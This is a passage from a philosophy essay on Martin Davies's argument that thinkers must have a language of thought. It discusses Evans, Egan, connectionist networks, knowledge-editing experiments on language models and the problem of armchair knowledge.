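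A defender of Davies could object that Ruth may be unable to reason about a fourth bachelor, Felix. If she learns that Felix is a bachelor but has no idea whether he is unmarried, then she doesn't know what it is for an arbitrary person to be a bachelor, and she fails Peacocke's condition. But suppose a process in her brain builds a new mechanism whenever she learns a new name. She could then reason about Felix, or anyone else, as easily as Nina does. Her mechanisms would have a common origin, but no single mechanism would carry out all the inferences. It is hard to see why she would therefore lack the concept. Davies could count the process that builds the mechanisms as the common state, but he would then have to relax his requirement that the common mechanism itself carry out the inferences.

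### Does one ability need one mechanism?

Evans preferred to say that a thought is structured because it is "a complex of the exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities", not because it is made up of several elements. He did not present the Generality Constraint as a claim about inner symbols, and Hilary Putnam, reviewing his book for the London Review of Books, took him to deny that thoughts are sentences or symbols in the mind or brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader tradition, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, in which concepts are abilities. For example, having the concept *cat* might mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them.

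Davies doesn't need Evans to agree with him about symbols, because a claim about abilities could have consequences for inner symbols that its author never intended. For example, if a figure on a flat sheet of paper has three straight sides, it follows that its angles add up to 180 degrees, even if the person describing it never mentioned angles. But Davies does need some reason to think that a single ability must have a single mechanism behind it, and ordinary abilities often don't. People keep their balance with the help of their eyes, their inner ears, and the sense of position in their joints. We speak of one ability to stand upright, even though people rely mainly on different mechanisms in the dark and in daylight.

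Grzankowski agrees with Evans that a thinker needs an ability to think of *a*, an ability to think of being F, and a general ability to combine the two. But he denies that we have to trace these abilities to a structure in the contents of thoughts or in their vehicles. He wants to explain generality at the level of ordinary mental states such as beliefs. Even if some further structure in the brain makes the abilities possible, saying that a person has them doesn't specify that structure. So Ruth, who can combine *bachelor* with any name she knows, can satisfy Evans's constraint even if her inferences aren't causally systematic.

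Egan objects that everyday psychology includes no claims about such mechanisms. She restates Davies's demand as a "uniform realization constraint", under which someone has a concept only if a single type of computational state underlies it and plays the same part in every mental process that involves the concept. Many neural networks don't meet this constraint. In networks Smolensky described, the patterns of activity for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar are similar, but no part of the activity is common to all of them. If brains turned out to work like this, Davies's argument would imply that we don't have the concept of coffee, and that we aren't believers. This is a form of eliminativism, the view that the beliefs and desires people ordinarily talk about don't exist.

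Davies accepts that his argument carries this risk. Someone might object that we cannot doubt that people think. He answers that for us to be certain of this whatever we found inside people's heads, thinking would have to be entirely a matter of behaviour, which he regards as a worse conclusion.

Egan takes a position between these options. She holds that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour and other mental states, and that ordinary psychology requires nothing more of them. Her example is a robot that acts exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. It has no beliefs of its own, since its behaviour doesn't come from inner states that play the roles of beliefs and desires. Similarly, Egan says, a man who killed someone because of a hypnotist's suggestion would not be convicted of murder, and people would be more likely to regard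 the hypnotist as the murderer. So being a thinker requires more than behaving like one, but Egan sees no sign that the extra requirement is a common mechanism for each concept.

Part of her evidence is that by the age of six or seven, children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention and can explain what people do. Yet nothing suggests they have any opinion about how beliefs are stored. Adults likewise agree remarkably well about what other people believe and want, although they have very different ideas, or none, about what beliefs are made of.

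This shows that people can use the concept of belief without having a theory of the brain, but it doesn't quite show that the concept sets no conditions on the brain. A six-year-old can recognize a banknote without knowing where banknotes come from, but a perfect copy made in somebody's garage is still a forgery. We can test whether origin matters to the concept of a banknote by asking what people would say about the copy once they knew where it came from. Similarly, we can test whether inner causes matter to the concept of thinking by asking what people would say about Ruth once they knew about her separate mechanisms. Many would probably say that she has the concept and an unusual brain, so the burden of proof is on Davies.

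Egan also argues that a cause which one science treats as a single thing need not be a single thing in a more basic science. Her example, the gene for sickle cell disease, is a poor one. She thought biochemists would be unlikely to find the gene significant as a unit, but in the 1950s Vernon Ingram had traced the disease to a change in one amino acid of haemoglobin. A better example is a company's bankruptcy, which can cause a hundred people to lose their jobs but which no physicist would expect to correspond to one type of physical event. Egan can therefore accept that mastery of the concept *bachelor* explains what someone infers about both Oscar and Elmer, and leave cognitive scientists to find out whether that mastery depends on one mechanism or several.

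Jürgen Schröder raised two objections to Davies's argument in 1998. One is that the definition of causal systematicity puts look-up tables in the same class as networks whose representations are spread over many units. Neither counts as causally systematic, but they seem very different. Such a network uses many of the same connections for Oscar and for Elmer, while a table has a separate entry for each. Schröder therefore revised the definition using the idea that one underlying structure can give a thing several dispositions, as the free electrons in copper make it a good conductor of both electricity and heat.

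His other complaint is that Davies begs the question when he argues that thought is causally systematic. This could happen because the phrase "because of their form" can refer either to a person's reasons or to the causes inside her. Asked why she thinks that Oscar is unmarried, Ruth says that he is a bachelor, and she says the same about Elmer, so in one good sense she draws both conclusions for the same reason. But each of her inferences has its own mechanism, so the phrase is false of her if it refers to inner causes. Step 2 is plausible if it concerns reasons, while Step 3 follows easily if "because" concerns inner mechanisms. To get from one to the other, we have to assume that people who have the same kind of reason in two cases also have the same kind of mechanism at work, which Davies's opponents deny.

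Davies can reply that we often distinguish a person's real reasons from the excuses she makes up afterwards by asking what actually moved her. If Ruth's answer about Elmer gives her real reason, her belief that he is a bachelor must have influenced her conclusion. But her mechanism for Elmer meets this condition, since it responds to that belief. The reply shows that her reasons must be causes, which Egan also accepts, but leaves open whether the causes of different inferences share a mechanism.

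### If systematicity is part of what thinking is

Andy Clark agrees with Evans that systematicity is part of the concept of thought, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Davies. For Clark, systematicity is a fact about when it is right to describe someone as having a thought. We wouldn't describe someone as thinking that John loves Mary unless she could also have a range of related thoughts. He argues that this gives us no reason to expect her inner states to have matching parts, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to treat systematicity as a surprising discovery that only inner sentences could explain.

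Brian McLaughlin answered that a truth about concepts can leave plenty to explain. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, but we can still ask why Oscar, a bachelor, never married. Likewise, even if nothing counts as a thinker unless its thoughts are systematic, we can ask how human beings meet that condition. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin restates Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to connectionists. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) also defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against Clark and several other critics.

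McLaughlin's answer seems right, but it helps Fodor and Pylyshyn more than Davies. Oscar may never have married because he was always at sea, but it doesn't follow that all bachelors are sailors. Similarly, to explain how human beings meet a condition, we have to find out what goes on inside them, but a different sort of thinker might meet it in a different way.

### Other deductive routes

Lycan's 1993 deductive argument is one of those that start from the range of thoughts people can have. It doesn't say that having a concept requires any particular inferences, so it avoids Fodor's objection to step 2. But the step from that range to structured symbols is weaker than it looks, because the card-suit mind has a perfectly systematic set of four thoughts even though none of its symbols has parts.

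Adding the premise that thought is productive, meaning that it has no limit in principle, might help the argument, but it still doesn't make parts logically necessary. An ideal thermometer could represent indefinitely many temperatures by the height of its mercury, although the column has no parts that work like words. Thoughts differ from temperatures in ways that make a thermometer-like mind very implausible, but an appeal to plausibility is again a comparison of explanations. Rumelhart and McClelland also refused to grant that thought has no limit in principle.

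Rey called his 1995 argument "not merely empirical", a more modest description than "deductive". It starts from the premise that a thinker must be able to move from some thoughts to others because of their logical form. Form can have such effects only if the thoughts have a logical structure that plays a causal role. Rey's argument is close to a version of Davies's that replaces *bachelor* with Peacocke's account of *and*. It is safer than the bachelor version because it is much easier to be wrong about who counts as a bachelor than to understand "and" while rejecting the inference from "P and Q" to "P".

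Rey's premise still contains the word "because". A mind could have one mechanism that takes it from "Oscar is tall and Elmer is short" to "Oscar is tall", and a separate mechanism for each of the other pairs of sentences it understands. If such a mind can reason, then reasoning doesn't require a common inner cause. If it can't, we need to know what it lacks, given that it draws the right conclusions and would give the right reasons for them. People reason about far too many sentences for a human brain to work this way, but that is a fact about human beings rather than about what reasoning requires, and it supports the sort of argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn were already making.

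## Does a common inner cause amount to an inner word?

Suppose Davies is right that everyone with the concept *bachelor* has a single mechanism, like Nina's, for concluding that bachelors are unmarried. He still has to get from a shared mechanism to something like a word in the mind. For this step he draws on Evans's account of what speakers know about their language but cannot state.

### A language of a hundred sentences

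Evans used a hundred sentences to separate two kinds of speaker. Each sentence joins one of ten names, *a* to *j*, to one of ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence containing *a* is about John, and every sentence containing *b* is about Harry. F means being bald and G means being happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

There are two obvious ways to write down what these sentences mean. One theory has 100 axioms (statements that it takes as given), one for each sentence. The other has 21. Ten give the bearers of the names, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and the last is the rule that a name joined to a predicate means that the predicate is true of whoever bears the name. These 21 axioms together imply the meanings of all 100 sentences, so the two theories give every sentence the same meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that many sets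 of axioms for English also have the same consequences, so if speakers know the axioms for English, we have to ask which set they know.

Evans answered that a speaker tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory if, for each word, she has one inner state that causally explains why she understands all ten sentences containing it. If she has a separate state for each sentence, she tacitly knows only the 100-axiom theory. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, notes that on this view a good theory of meaning has to fit the causal structure of a speaker's physical states, presumably states of her brain.

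*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes Davies's notion of tacit knowledge as more than getting the meanings right, which speakers of both kinds do, but less than having the axioms written down inside and consulting them. Tacit knowledge also differs from ordinary knowledge. Davies noted in 1989 that a speaker can't consciously access what she tacitly knows, that it may involve concepts she has only tacitly, and that it doesn't combine with her other beliefs to yield new conclusions.

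### How to tell the speakers apart

The two speakers learn differently. Ten well-chosen sentences, such as "Fa" and "Gb", contain every word of the language. If a learner can tell which half of each sentence is the name, and forms a state for each word, she can understand the other 90 sentences the first time she hears them. A learner who forms a state for each sentence needs someone to explain all 100.

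Suppose that a speaker suffers a mild injury and no longer understands "Fa". She still understands F in "Fb" and "Fc", so the trouble seems to be with the name. If one state underlies her understanding of *a*, she should also have lost the other nine sentences about John. If she still understands all nine, no state for the name can have been responsible for the ten. A speaker who loses "Fa" but still understands the other nine sentences containing *a* and the other nine containing F looks very much like someone who learned the sentences as a list.

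Revision is a third source of evidence. Suppose she discovers that "Fa" is about Paul, not John, because *a* is Paul's name. If she has a single state for *a*, correcting it also corrects her understanding of the other nine sentences. If she has separate states, she may go on taking "Ga" to mean that John is happy until someone corrects her. But even with separate states, she could notice the pattern and deliberately correct the other nine herself. Revision is therefore weaker evidence than loss through injury, which isn't deliberate.

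Another possibility is that a speaker has one state for *a* with the first five predicates and another for *a* with the rest. She could then lose John's sentences five at a time. The pattern of losses can therefore reveal how finely her knowledge is divided. But it can also mislead, since separate states close together in the brain could fail together, as Ruth's three mechanisms would if they lost their blood supply.

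### From a common cause to syntax

Davies applies the same idea to thoughts. In Evans's language, the letter *a* visibly appears in all ten sentences, and we only have to ask whether the speaker makes use of it. But we cannot see whether the thoughts that Oscar is a bachelor and that Elmer is a bachelor have anything in common besides their subject matter, so the argument has to establish that they do.

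It does so by examining how Nina's mechanism could work. The mechanism is physical, so it can't respond directly to what a thought means. Yet it acts on her thoughts that someone is a bachelor and not on her thoughts that someone is tall. So her bachelor thoughts must share some physical property that sets the mechanism off. This property corresponds to a meaning, since the thoughts that have it are the ones about being a bachelor. It also has effects, since it leads Nina to conclude that someone is unmarried. For Davies, a property that corresponds to a meaning and determines what a state causes is a syntactic property. Budding warns readers that grammarians use the word differently.

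One could object that a single mechanism can accept inputs that have nothing in common. A border officer lets people through if they show a passport, an identity card or a refugee travel document, and these may look nothing alike. But the officer has to recognize each kind of document before she opens the gate, and only the opening of the gate is the same in every case. Davies could say something similar about Nina. If her mechanism recognized her thoughts about Oscar and Elmer in two unrelated ways, those first stages would be separate mechanisms, and the syntactic property would belong to a later state, where the two routes meet. This is a fair answer, but the inner word might then be a property of that later state and not of the thought that Oscar is a bachelor.

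### Three machines

Consider three machines that receive a sentence of Evans's language and display its meaning. The network uses distributed representations, which are patterns of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many things.

| Machine | How it deals with "Fa" | A small change inside it | Effect on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Finds an entry for the whole sentence | Rewrite the entry for "Fa" | One answer changes |
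| Rule-following program | Looks up "a" and "F" separately and joins the results | Make "a" stand for Paul | Ten answers change |
| Network with distributed representations | Turns the letters into a pattern of activity, and the pattern into an answer | Alter a few weights | Many answers may get slightly worse, including some without "a" |

In the look-up table, the letter *a* goes with a meaning but is not a syntactic property in Davies's sense. The machine matches the letter separately for each sentence to find the right entry, and it has no part whose function is to connect *a* with John. The program also consults tables, but its entries are for words rather than whole sentences. One of those entries has the function of connecting *a* with John, so *a* is a syntactic property in the program.

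A network with one unit for each word, where the same unit is active whenever a sentence is about John, has a syntactic property for John just as the program does. The harder case, and the one Davies doubts, is a network whose patterns shift with context, as Smolensky's patterns for coffee do. Since those patterns have no part in common, Davies concluded that they lack a shared syntactic property. Without one, nothing ensures that all the inputs about coffee engage the same mechanism. This is the source of what Davies calls a prima facie tension with connectionism in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*.

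I don't think the conclusion follows. Imagine a network with only three units, where the patterns are:

- coffee in a cup: (1, 1, 0)
- coffee in a jar: (1, 0, 1)
- coffee with sugar: (0, 1, 1)

No unit is active in all three. Suppose that the patterns for tea are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that a later unit adds up the three activations and becomes active only if

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 > 1.5$$

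The total is 2 for every coffee pattern and 1 for every tea pattern, so the later unit responds to coffee in all three contexts and never to tea. The coffee patterns therefore do share a property, a total above 1.5, which goes with a meaning and determines whether the later unit responds. Units in ordinary networks also respond to weighted sums, so the lack of a single unit that always accompanies coffee is little evidence about whether the network has a syntactic property for it. We would have to measure a trained network to find out whether it has one.

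Davies could require a syntactic property to be a recognizable piece of the pattern, such as a unit that is always active. But then his inference to syntax fails, because one mechanism can treat all the coffee patterns alike even though they share no such piece. If he instead counts a total above 1.5 as syntactic, the inference avoids this problem, but he loses his reason for expecting networks to lack syntax.

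### Is this syntax enough for a language?

Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that thoughts belong to a language of thought. A vending machine, for example, identifies a coin by its weight, which correlates with the coin's value and determines whether the machine releases a bar of chocolate. By Davies's definition, weight is a syntactic property of coins. But no part of the coin is a word for its value, and coins don't combine into sentences.

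A defender of Davies can point out that a thought takes part in many patterns of inference at once. Nina's thought that Oscar is a bachelor leads her to conclude that he is unmarried, just as her thought that Elmer is a bachelor leads her to conclude that Elmer is unmarried. Because Oscar works at her office, the thought may also lead her to conclude that someone there is a bachelor, just as the thought that Oscar is tall leads her to conclude that someone there is tall. If each pattern has a single mechanism behind it, the thought needs one property that it shares with other thoughts about bachelors and another that it shares with other thoughts about Oscar. These two properties, one for the predicate and one for the subject, can vary independently, which makes them much more like a sentence than a coin's weight is.

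This improves the argument, but it won't satisfy everyone. A coin could have a weight that indicates its value and a colour that indicates its country, but you couldn't remove the colour and keep the rest, just as you couldn't with the painting of the red dog. Fodor and Pylyshyn require complex representations to have syntactic parts, and Lormand takes "parts" literally. For Lormand, the parts may be spread out in space, like written words, or in time, like spoken ones, but they must be symbols themselves. On the weaker standard, which requires only that some computation could recover the constituents, Davies's two properties may be enough.

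Lormand accepts the literal standard but argues that Smolensky's coffee patterns, examined carefully, do contain syntactic parts. He makes the same claim about Smolensky's tensor products, a method of encoding structures as sums of vectors. Smolensky designed such models as an alternative to the classical picture, but as Aydede explains in *Language of Thought*, the core claim behind them was that networks can have a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. So the disagreement is not simply between supporters and opponents of neural networks. Davies's remarks about typical networks don't rule out one designed to have this structure. They also don't describe a network with one unit for each whole thought, which lacks the required structure for the same reason a look-up table does.

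### Should networks and tables go together?

Schröder amended Davies's criterion so that it would no longer group distributed networks with look-up tables. In his version, the test is whether several dispositions share one categorical base, which is the underlying structure that gives a thing its dispositions. A network's pattern of weights could be a single base for all its inferences about bachelors, while a table has a separate base for each entry.

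The amendment separates networks from tables, but its condition seems too easy to meet. A network trained both to answer questions about bachelors and to forecast the weather may use the same weights for both tasks. If sharing a base were enough, the criterion would group the network's forecasts with its inferences about bachelors. The criterion needs to identify the structure responsible for the bachelor inferences in particular, which takes us back towards Davies's common mechanism.

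A common base is also of little use to Davies in his argument for inner words. A difference in voltage makes copper carry a current, and a difference in temperature makes it carry heat. The same electrons respond to both, but these causes need not share any property that matters here. So if we know only that two inferences have the same base, we can't conclude that the thoughts they start from share a syntactic property. Schröder also thought that a rule could be psychologically real without being causally efficacious. On that view, "bachelors are unmarried" might correctly describe how someone's mind is organized even if no state in her is devoted solely to applying that rule.

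### Does a language model meet the condition?

Budding argues that Davies's requirement of an identical shared property is too strict for language models, and that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have nearby vectors, which lead the model to process them in similar ways. On this view, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" can engage the same mechanism without sharing a component.

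Nearness alone is not enough, because it comes in degrees. The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" are probably near each other too, so we need to know whether some later process treats everything on one side of a boundary as coffee. The three-unit network has such a boundary at 1.5. A standard transformer starts with the same vector for a given token wherever it occurs, apart from any information about its position, so Budding's further claim that language models lack identical representations at their input layers is not quite right. The starting vector is rather like the letter *a* on the page, in that it guarantees a shared property in the words the model receives, but the states the model computes from them may not share one.

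As evidence of a common cause, Budding cites an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited weights in the middle layers of GPT-J, an early language model. They might, for example, edit the weights to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Successful edits also changed the model's answers to paraphrases of the original prompt, and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged. This resembles Evans's test of revision, where correcting one sentence corrects others.

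But paraphrases are a much easier test than Evans's. They express one fact in different ways, like ten wordings of "Fa", whereas Evans asked about ten different facts concerning John. A model with a single unstructured state for the whole fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could pass the paraphrase test, just as the card-suit mind could recognize its heart in any handwriting. To find a state for the tower itself, one would have to change what the name refers to in the model and see whether its answers about the tower's height, age and builder changed together. Budding also points to a 2023 finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

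### How much would the argument prove?

If Davies's argument is sound, the vehicles of conceptual thoughts have structure, and that structure affects what a thinker infers. The argument doesn't show that every representation in the mind is structured. Evans's example of the brain locating a sound falls outside it, because the brain can do this without having concepts of the things it represents. The language of thought hypothesis doesn't require every representation to be structured either, since, as Lormand points out, it could be true even if the systems for smell and movement contained no complex symbols.

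The argument doesn't show that the inner code is innate either. It is about what Nina's mechanism does, and she might have acquired that mechanism at six by asking her mother what a bachelor was. A syntactic property also need not be digital. The later unit in the three-unit network would respond the same way to totals of 1.6, 2 or 2.37, so the units that feed it could vary continuously, with no fixed set of symbols for the network to distinguish. Someone who accepted every step of the argument could agree with Piccinini that the language of thought is nonclassical.

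The argument also fails to meet Lormand's condition that the complex symbols of a language of thought must be able to express whatever the thinker can understand in the complex expressions of her natural language. A mind limited to the hundred thoughts of Evans's language, with one state for each name and one for each predicate, could have all the syntactic properties that Davies requires and still have no general way to negate a thought or to join two thoughts with "if".

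## Can anyone know from the armchair how a mind is built?

Suppose that Nina reads Davies's argument that every thinker has a language of thought, and that it convinces her. She can then reason as follows without leaving her chair:

1. I am a thinker.
2. If I am a thinker, then I have a language of thought.
3. So I have a language of thought.

The thinker knows the first premise because she notices that she is thinking. She accepts the second because of an argument about what it takes to have a concept. The conclusion plainly follows, but it is about how her brain processes information. We would expect scientists to need experiments to find that out, just as they did to learn what the liver does.

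Davies calls this the problem of armchair knowledge and discusses it at length in a chapter of Nuccetelli's collection *New Essays on Semantic Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2003). It arises whenever someone has an armchair warrant (a justification good enough for knowledge) for each premise of an obviously valid argument, but it seems implausible that she could settle from the armchair whether the conclusion is true.

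Nina has four options. She can doubt that she is a thinker, reject the philosophical premise, accept that she has learned by reflection how her mind is built, or deny that her warrants for the premises give her a warrant for the conclusion.

### A parallel puzzle about water

Michael McKinsey had raised a similar puzzle in 1991 about externalism, the view that what people think depends partly on their surroundings. The usual example is Hilary Putnam's story of a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is some chemical other than H₂O. Nina's double on that planet also says "Water is wet", but she has never encountered water. Externalists say her belief is about the other liquid, so it differs from Nina's, even if the two women are alike on the inside.

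On a strong version of this view, nobody can think that water is wet unless there is, or has been, water in her surroundings. McKinsey argued that three claims then conflict:

- Nina can know a priori that she is thinking that water is wet.
- Her thinking this implies that her surroundings contain, or have contained, water.
- Nobody can know a priori that her surroundings contain, or have contained, water.

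If the first two claims are true, Nina can deduce from something she knows a priori that there is or has been water around her, which contradicts the third claim. McKinsey concluded that externalism is incompatible with the view that we can always know what we are thinking without investigating the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Descartes apparently held a view of that kind, believing that he could know what his thoughts were about while suspending judgment about everything around him.

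McKinsey later gave up the claim about self-knowledge. In his example, George walks past and Laura thinks that he is cute. Her thought is about George himself, so it implies that George exists, which she can't know a priori. McKinsey infers that she can't know a priori that she is having this thought. He allows that she may know other things about her thinking a priori, as long as they don't imply that anything outside her exists.

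Nina can't make the same retreat in the puzzle about inner sentences. Her first premise is only that she is a thinker. It isn't about water or George, and it would be true whatever she was thinking about.

### Doubting that we are thinkers

Some philosophers have taken seriously the possibility that nobody has beliefs in the ordinary sense. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon built two small neural networks to show how science might lead us to that conclusion. They trained the first to judge sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units to encode the sentence, four hidden units, and one output unit to give the verdict. They trained the second on the same sixteen sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

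If these networks were people, we would say the second has a belief that the first lacks. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not identify anything in the second network as its belief that fish have eggs. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and each network had many weights that it used to judge every sentence.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought this mattered because, as Egan explains, they attribute to everyday psychology a view called propositional modularity, on which beliefs and desires have meanings, cause behaviour and can come and go one at a time. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could take her to the office, but we assume that there is a fact about which one did this morning. We also assume that Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that he unplugged the phone. In the networks, the same weights contribute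 to every verdict, so Ramsey, Stich and Garon saw no sense in asking which stored fact had produced a particular verdict. They concluded that if such networks were the best models of human memory, then beliefs would not exist, just as phlogiston (the substance that burning things were once thought to release) does not exist.

Egan objects that a representation can have effects even if it is spread over the whole network. She cites Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel's description of a simple network in which one spread-out representation can be added or deleted. She also doubts that people ever lose exactly one belief, since Henry must also have forgotten that nobody can reach him by phone. The comparison between the two networks is weak evidence in any case. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights throughout even if they learn the same sentences,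 so a widespread difference doesn't show that a network lacks an identifiable way of storing the extra sentence.

More discoveries about the brain would count against our being thinkers if Davies is right than if only Ramsey, Stich and Garon are. The card-suit mind has a separate state for each of its four thoughts, so it could satisfy their requirement of propositional modularity. But none of those states has parts, so by Davies's standard it would not be a thinker.

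A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure is. If being a thinker entails having a language of thought, then every possibility in which Nina is a thinker is also one in which she has a language of thought. So the first can't be more probable than the second:

$$P(\text{thinker}) \leq P(\text{language of thought})$$

If Nina considers the scientific evidence and gives the language of thought hypothesis a probability of 0.6, she can give a probability of at most 0.6 to being a thinker. She would have to allow at least a 40 per cent chance that she has never had a thought. That possibility is hard to take seriously, since she has to think to consider it.

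Davies agrees that we can't seriously give up the view that we think. He suggests that our concept of a thinker has two components. One is a set of examples, which includes us, whatever else may be a thinker. The other is a theory that thinkers have a language of thought. Normally we would count as thinkers on both, but in what Davies calls a disobliging world, where we lack a language of thought, we would count as thinkers only on the first. We would then have to revise the concept so that it still applied to us and preserved as much as possible of how we ordinarily explain one another's behaviour.

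Something similar happened to the concept of an atom. Chemists had many examples of atoms and a theory that atoms could not be divided. When physicists learned to split them, people gave up that part of the theory and still counted the examples as atoms. If the concept of a thinker would change in the same way, evidence against inner sentences would give us no reason to doubt that we think. But the second premise of Nina's argument would then have to be revised.

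### Rejecting the philosophical premise

Since Nina can hardly doubt the first premise, the calculation puts pressure on the second. She may not be certain of it, of course, because philosophical arguments often contain mistakes. Let *c* be her probability for the premise, taken to mean only that she is not a thinker without a language of thought. The probability that she *is* a thinker without one is then 1 − *c*, and the bound becomes:

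$$P(\text{thinker}) \leq P(\text{language of thought}) + (1 - c)$$

Suppose she is 0.99 confident that she is a thinker and 0.6 confident that she has a language of thought. Then 1 − *c* must be at least 0.39, so *c*, her confidence in Davies's conditional, can be at most 0.61. If she is almost certain that she thinks, she can be only slightly more confident in the conditional than in the language of thought hypothesis.

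The calculation doesn't determine which number she should change. If she finds Davies's argument overwhelming, she could raise her probability for the language of thought to 0.95. But she can't remain almost certain that she thinks, be almost certain of the argument, and still regard the scientific question as wide open. Davies doesn't commit himself to that combination, because he says that we may turn out not to have a language of thought but not how likely this is.

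There are independent reasons to doubt the second premise. Many people would credit Ruth with the concept *bachelor* despite her separate mechanisms, and Egan denies that everyday psychology substantively constrains the mind's machinery. If Egan is right, it is false, and Nina cannot reach the conclusion from the armchair.

Davies thinks it would be hasty to reject his argument just because it leads to this puzzle, since other philosophical arguments lead to similar ones. He adapts a case from Gareth Evans in which someone lies in a hospital bed in the dark and thinks, "There's a bottle of whiskey just here". Evans held that to think about a place in this way, a person must either stay in a stable relation to it or keep track of her own movement. If she were moving down a corridor without knowing it, she would have no particular place in mind. So if she knows she is having the thought, and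 knows Evans's theory, she seems able to deduce that nobody is moving her bed without her knowledge.

This case shows that the puzzle is not limited to inner sentences, but it gives us little reason to keep the premises that produce it. We could just as well say that the patient has a confused thought about a place and that Evans's condition is too strict. If several philosophical theories imply that we can learn surprising facts by reflection alone, we might doubt all of them.

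### Accepting that reflection reveals the mind's structure

Nina could also accept the conclusion and say that she has learned something about her mind by an unusual route. Ted Warfield and Sarah Sawyer welcome the parallel conclusion about water. They hold that reflecting on our own thoughts, combined with externalism, can give us knowledge of the external world, which we can use against sceptics who doubt that it exists.

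Brian McLaughlin, in Nuccetelli's collection, says it may be only an empiricist dogma that nobody can know a priori that the external world exists. But he thinks anyone who takes this line faces the formidable challenge of defending both premises well enough to outweigh our strong sense that we can't know such things by reflection. Donald Davidson held that a creature could think only if it had a history of interacting with its surroundings and with other people, so a perfect copy of him that had just come into existence in a swamp would have no thoughts. If we could know a priori that thinking requires such a history, we could prove from the armchair that we didn't come into existence a moment ago. McLaughlin sees no way to meet the challenge in that case.

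He also points out that the challenge extends beyond claims about the outside world to any theory on which we can know a priori both that we think and that thinking requires an inner state with a particular causal role. The language of thought hypothesis attributes causal roles to the parts of inner states, so Nina faces the challenge too.

Following Hartry Field, McLaughlin distinguishes two senses of "a priori". A belief is weakly a priori if its warrant doesn't come from empirical evidence, and strongly a priori if, in addition, no empirical evidence could outweigh that warrant. For example, a chess player might work out by reflection that a position is lost, but give up this belief when a reliable computer finds a winning move. Her original belief was only weakly a priori.

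Nina's claim to armchair knowledge is less extravagant if she claims only the weak kind. She can plausibly learn a little about her inner workings through reflection. If her thoughts depend on her brain and she has had two different thoughts, then her brain must be capable of more than one state. This conclusion is uncontroversial because it is compatible with almost any account of how brains work. The language of thought hypothesis is much more specific, and scientists have serious models of the mind on which it is false. We should expect more of an armchair argument when its conclusion excludes more rival models. An argument that depends on a disputed claim about what concepts require doesn't seem strong enough to exclude them all.

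### Denying that the warrant passes on

Davies takes the fourth way out. He holds that Nina can know both premises from the armchair and see that the conclusion follows, but still can't reason from them to settle whether the conclusion is true. He draws on an idea that Crispin Wright introduced in 1985.

In one of Wright's examples, you are sitting in a football stadium and see a player kick the ball between the posts. This gives you excellent evidence that someone has scored a goal. It follows that the match won't finish without a goal, which you have just learned. It also follows that a football match is taking place, but you didn't learn this by seeing the goal. If you had wondered whether you were watching actors rehearse for a film, seeing the ball go in wouldn't have helped, because actors could have kicked it there too. The kick was evidence of a goal only because you already took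 it for granted that you were watching a match.

In such a case, Wright says, the warrant for the premise fails to transmit to the conclusion. A valid argument transmits warrant, or justification, if someone can acquire a warrant for its conclusion, perhaps for the first time, by reasoning from its premises. Closure requires only that anyone who has a warrant for the premises also has some warrant for the conclusion. You were already justified in believing that a match was taking place, so closure holds even though transmission fails.

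Davies tried to say in general when transmission fails. His first attempt, in 1998, contained two "limitation principles", and he revised both twice. In the table, "it" refers to the premise in question.

| Principle | Warrant does not pass from the premises to the conclusion if, for one of the premises: | Does it block Nina's argument? |
|---|---|---|
| First, early version | the conclusion's truth is a precondition of our warrant for it counting as a warrant | Only if any necessary condition is a precondition |
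| Second, early version | the conclusion's truth is a precondition of the person's being able to believe it at all | Yes |
| First, revised version | its warrant counts as one only given certain background assumptions, and no one can rationally accept these while doubting the conclusion | Apparently not |
| Second, revised version | no one can rationally accept that there is such a proposition for her to think while doubting the conclusion | No |
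| First, generalized version | its warrant counts as one only given certain background assumptions, and no one can rationally accept both these and the warrants for the other premises while doubting the conclusion | Yes, if the generalized second principle follows from it, as Davies suggests |
| Second, generalized version | no one can rationally accept both that there is such a proposition for her to think and the warrants for the other premises while doubting the conclusion | Yes |

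The early second principle blocks Nina's argument because, if Davies is right, she couldn't believe anything without a language of thought. But Davies came to regard the principle as ad hoc, and it has counterexamples if a precondition is simply any necessary condition. For example, a child who has never heard of brains might learn from a doctor that her brain is healthy, and infer that she has one. She couldn't have believed the doctor without a brain, but she has still learned that she has one.

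Davies looked for better reasons for his principles by comparing failed transmission to begging the question. He used Frank Jackson's account, on which an argument begs the question if anyone sane who doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs that made the evidence for the premises worthless. For example, if your friend thinks that you are both watching a film rehearsal, you can't change her mind by telling her about the goal. The revised first principle applies the same test to one person's reasoning.

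That version works well for football but not for Nina. Davies suggests two sources for her warrant for "I am a thinker". She is one of the standard examples of a thinker, and she is aware of her own conscious thoughts. He finds no obvious background assumption that would lead her from doubting the language of thought to doubting either of these. The revised second principle doesn't apply either. Nina can, as many philosophers do, accept that the concept of a thinker makes sense, and therefore that "I am a thinker" expresses something that can be thought, while doubting that she has inner sentences.

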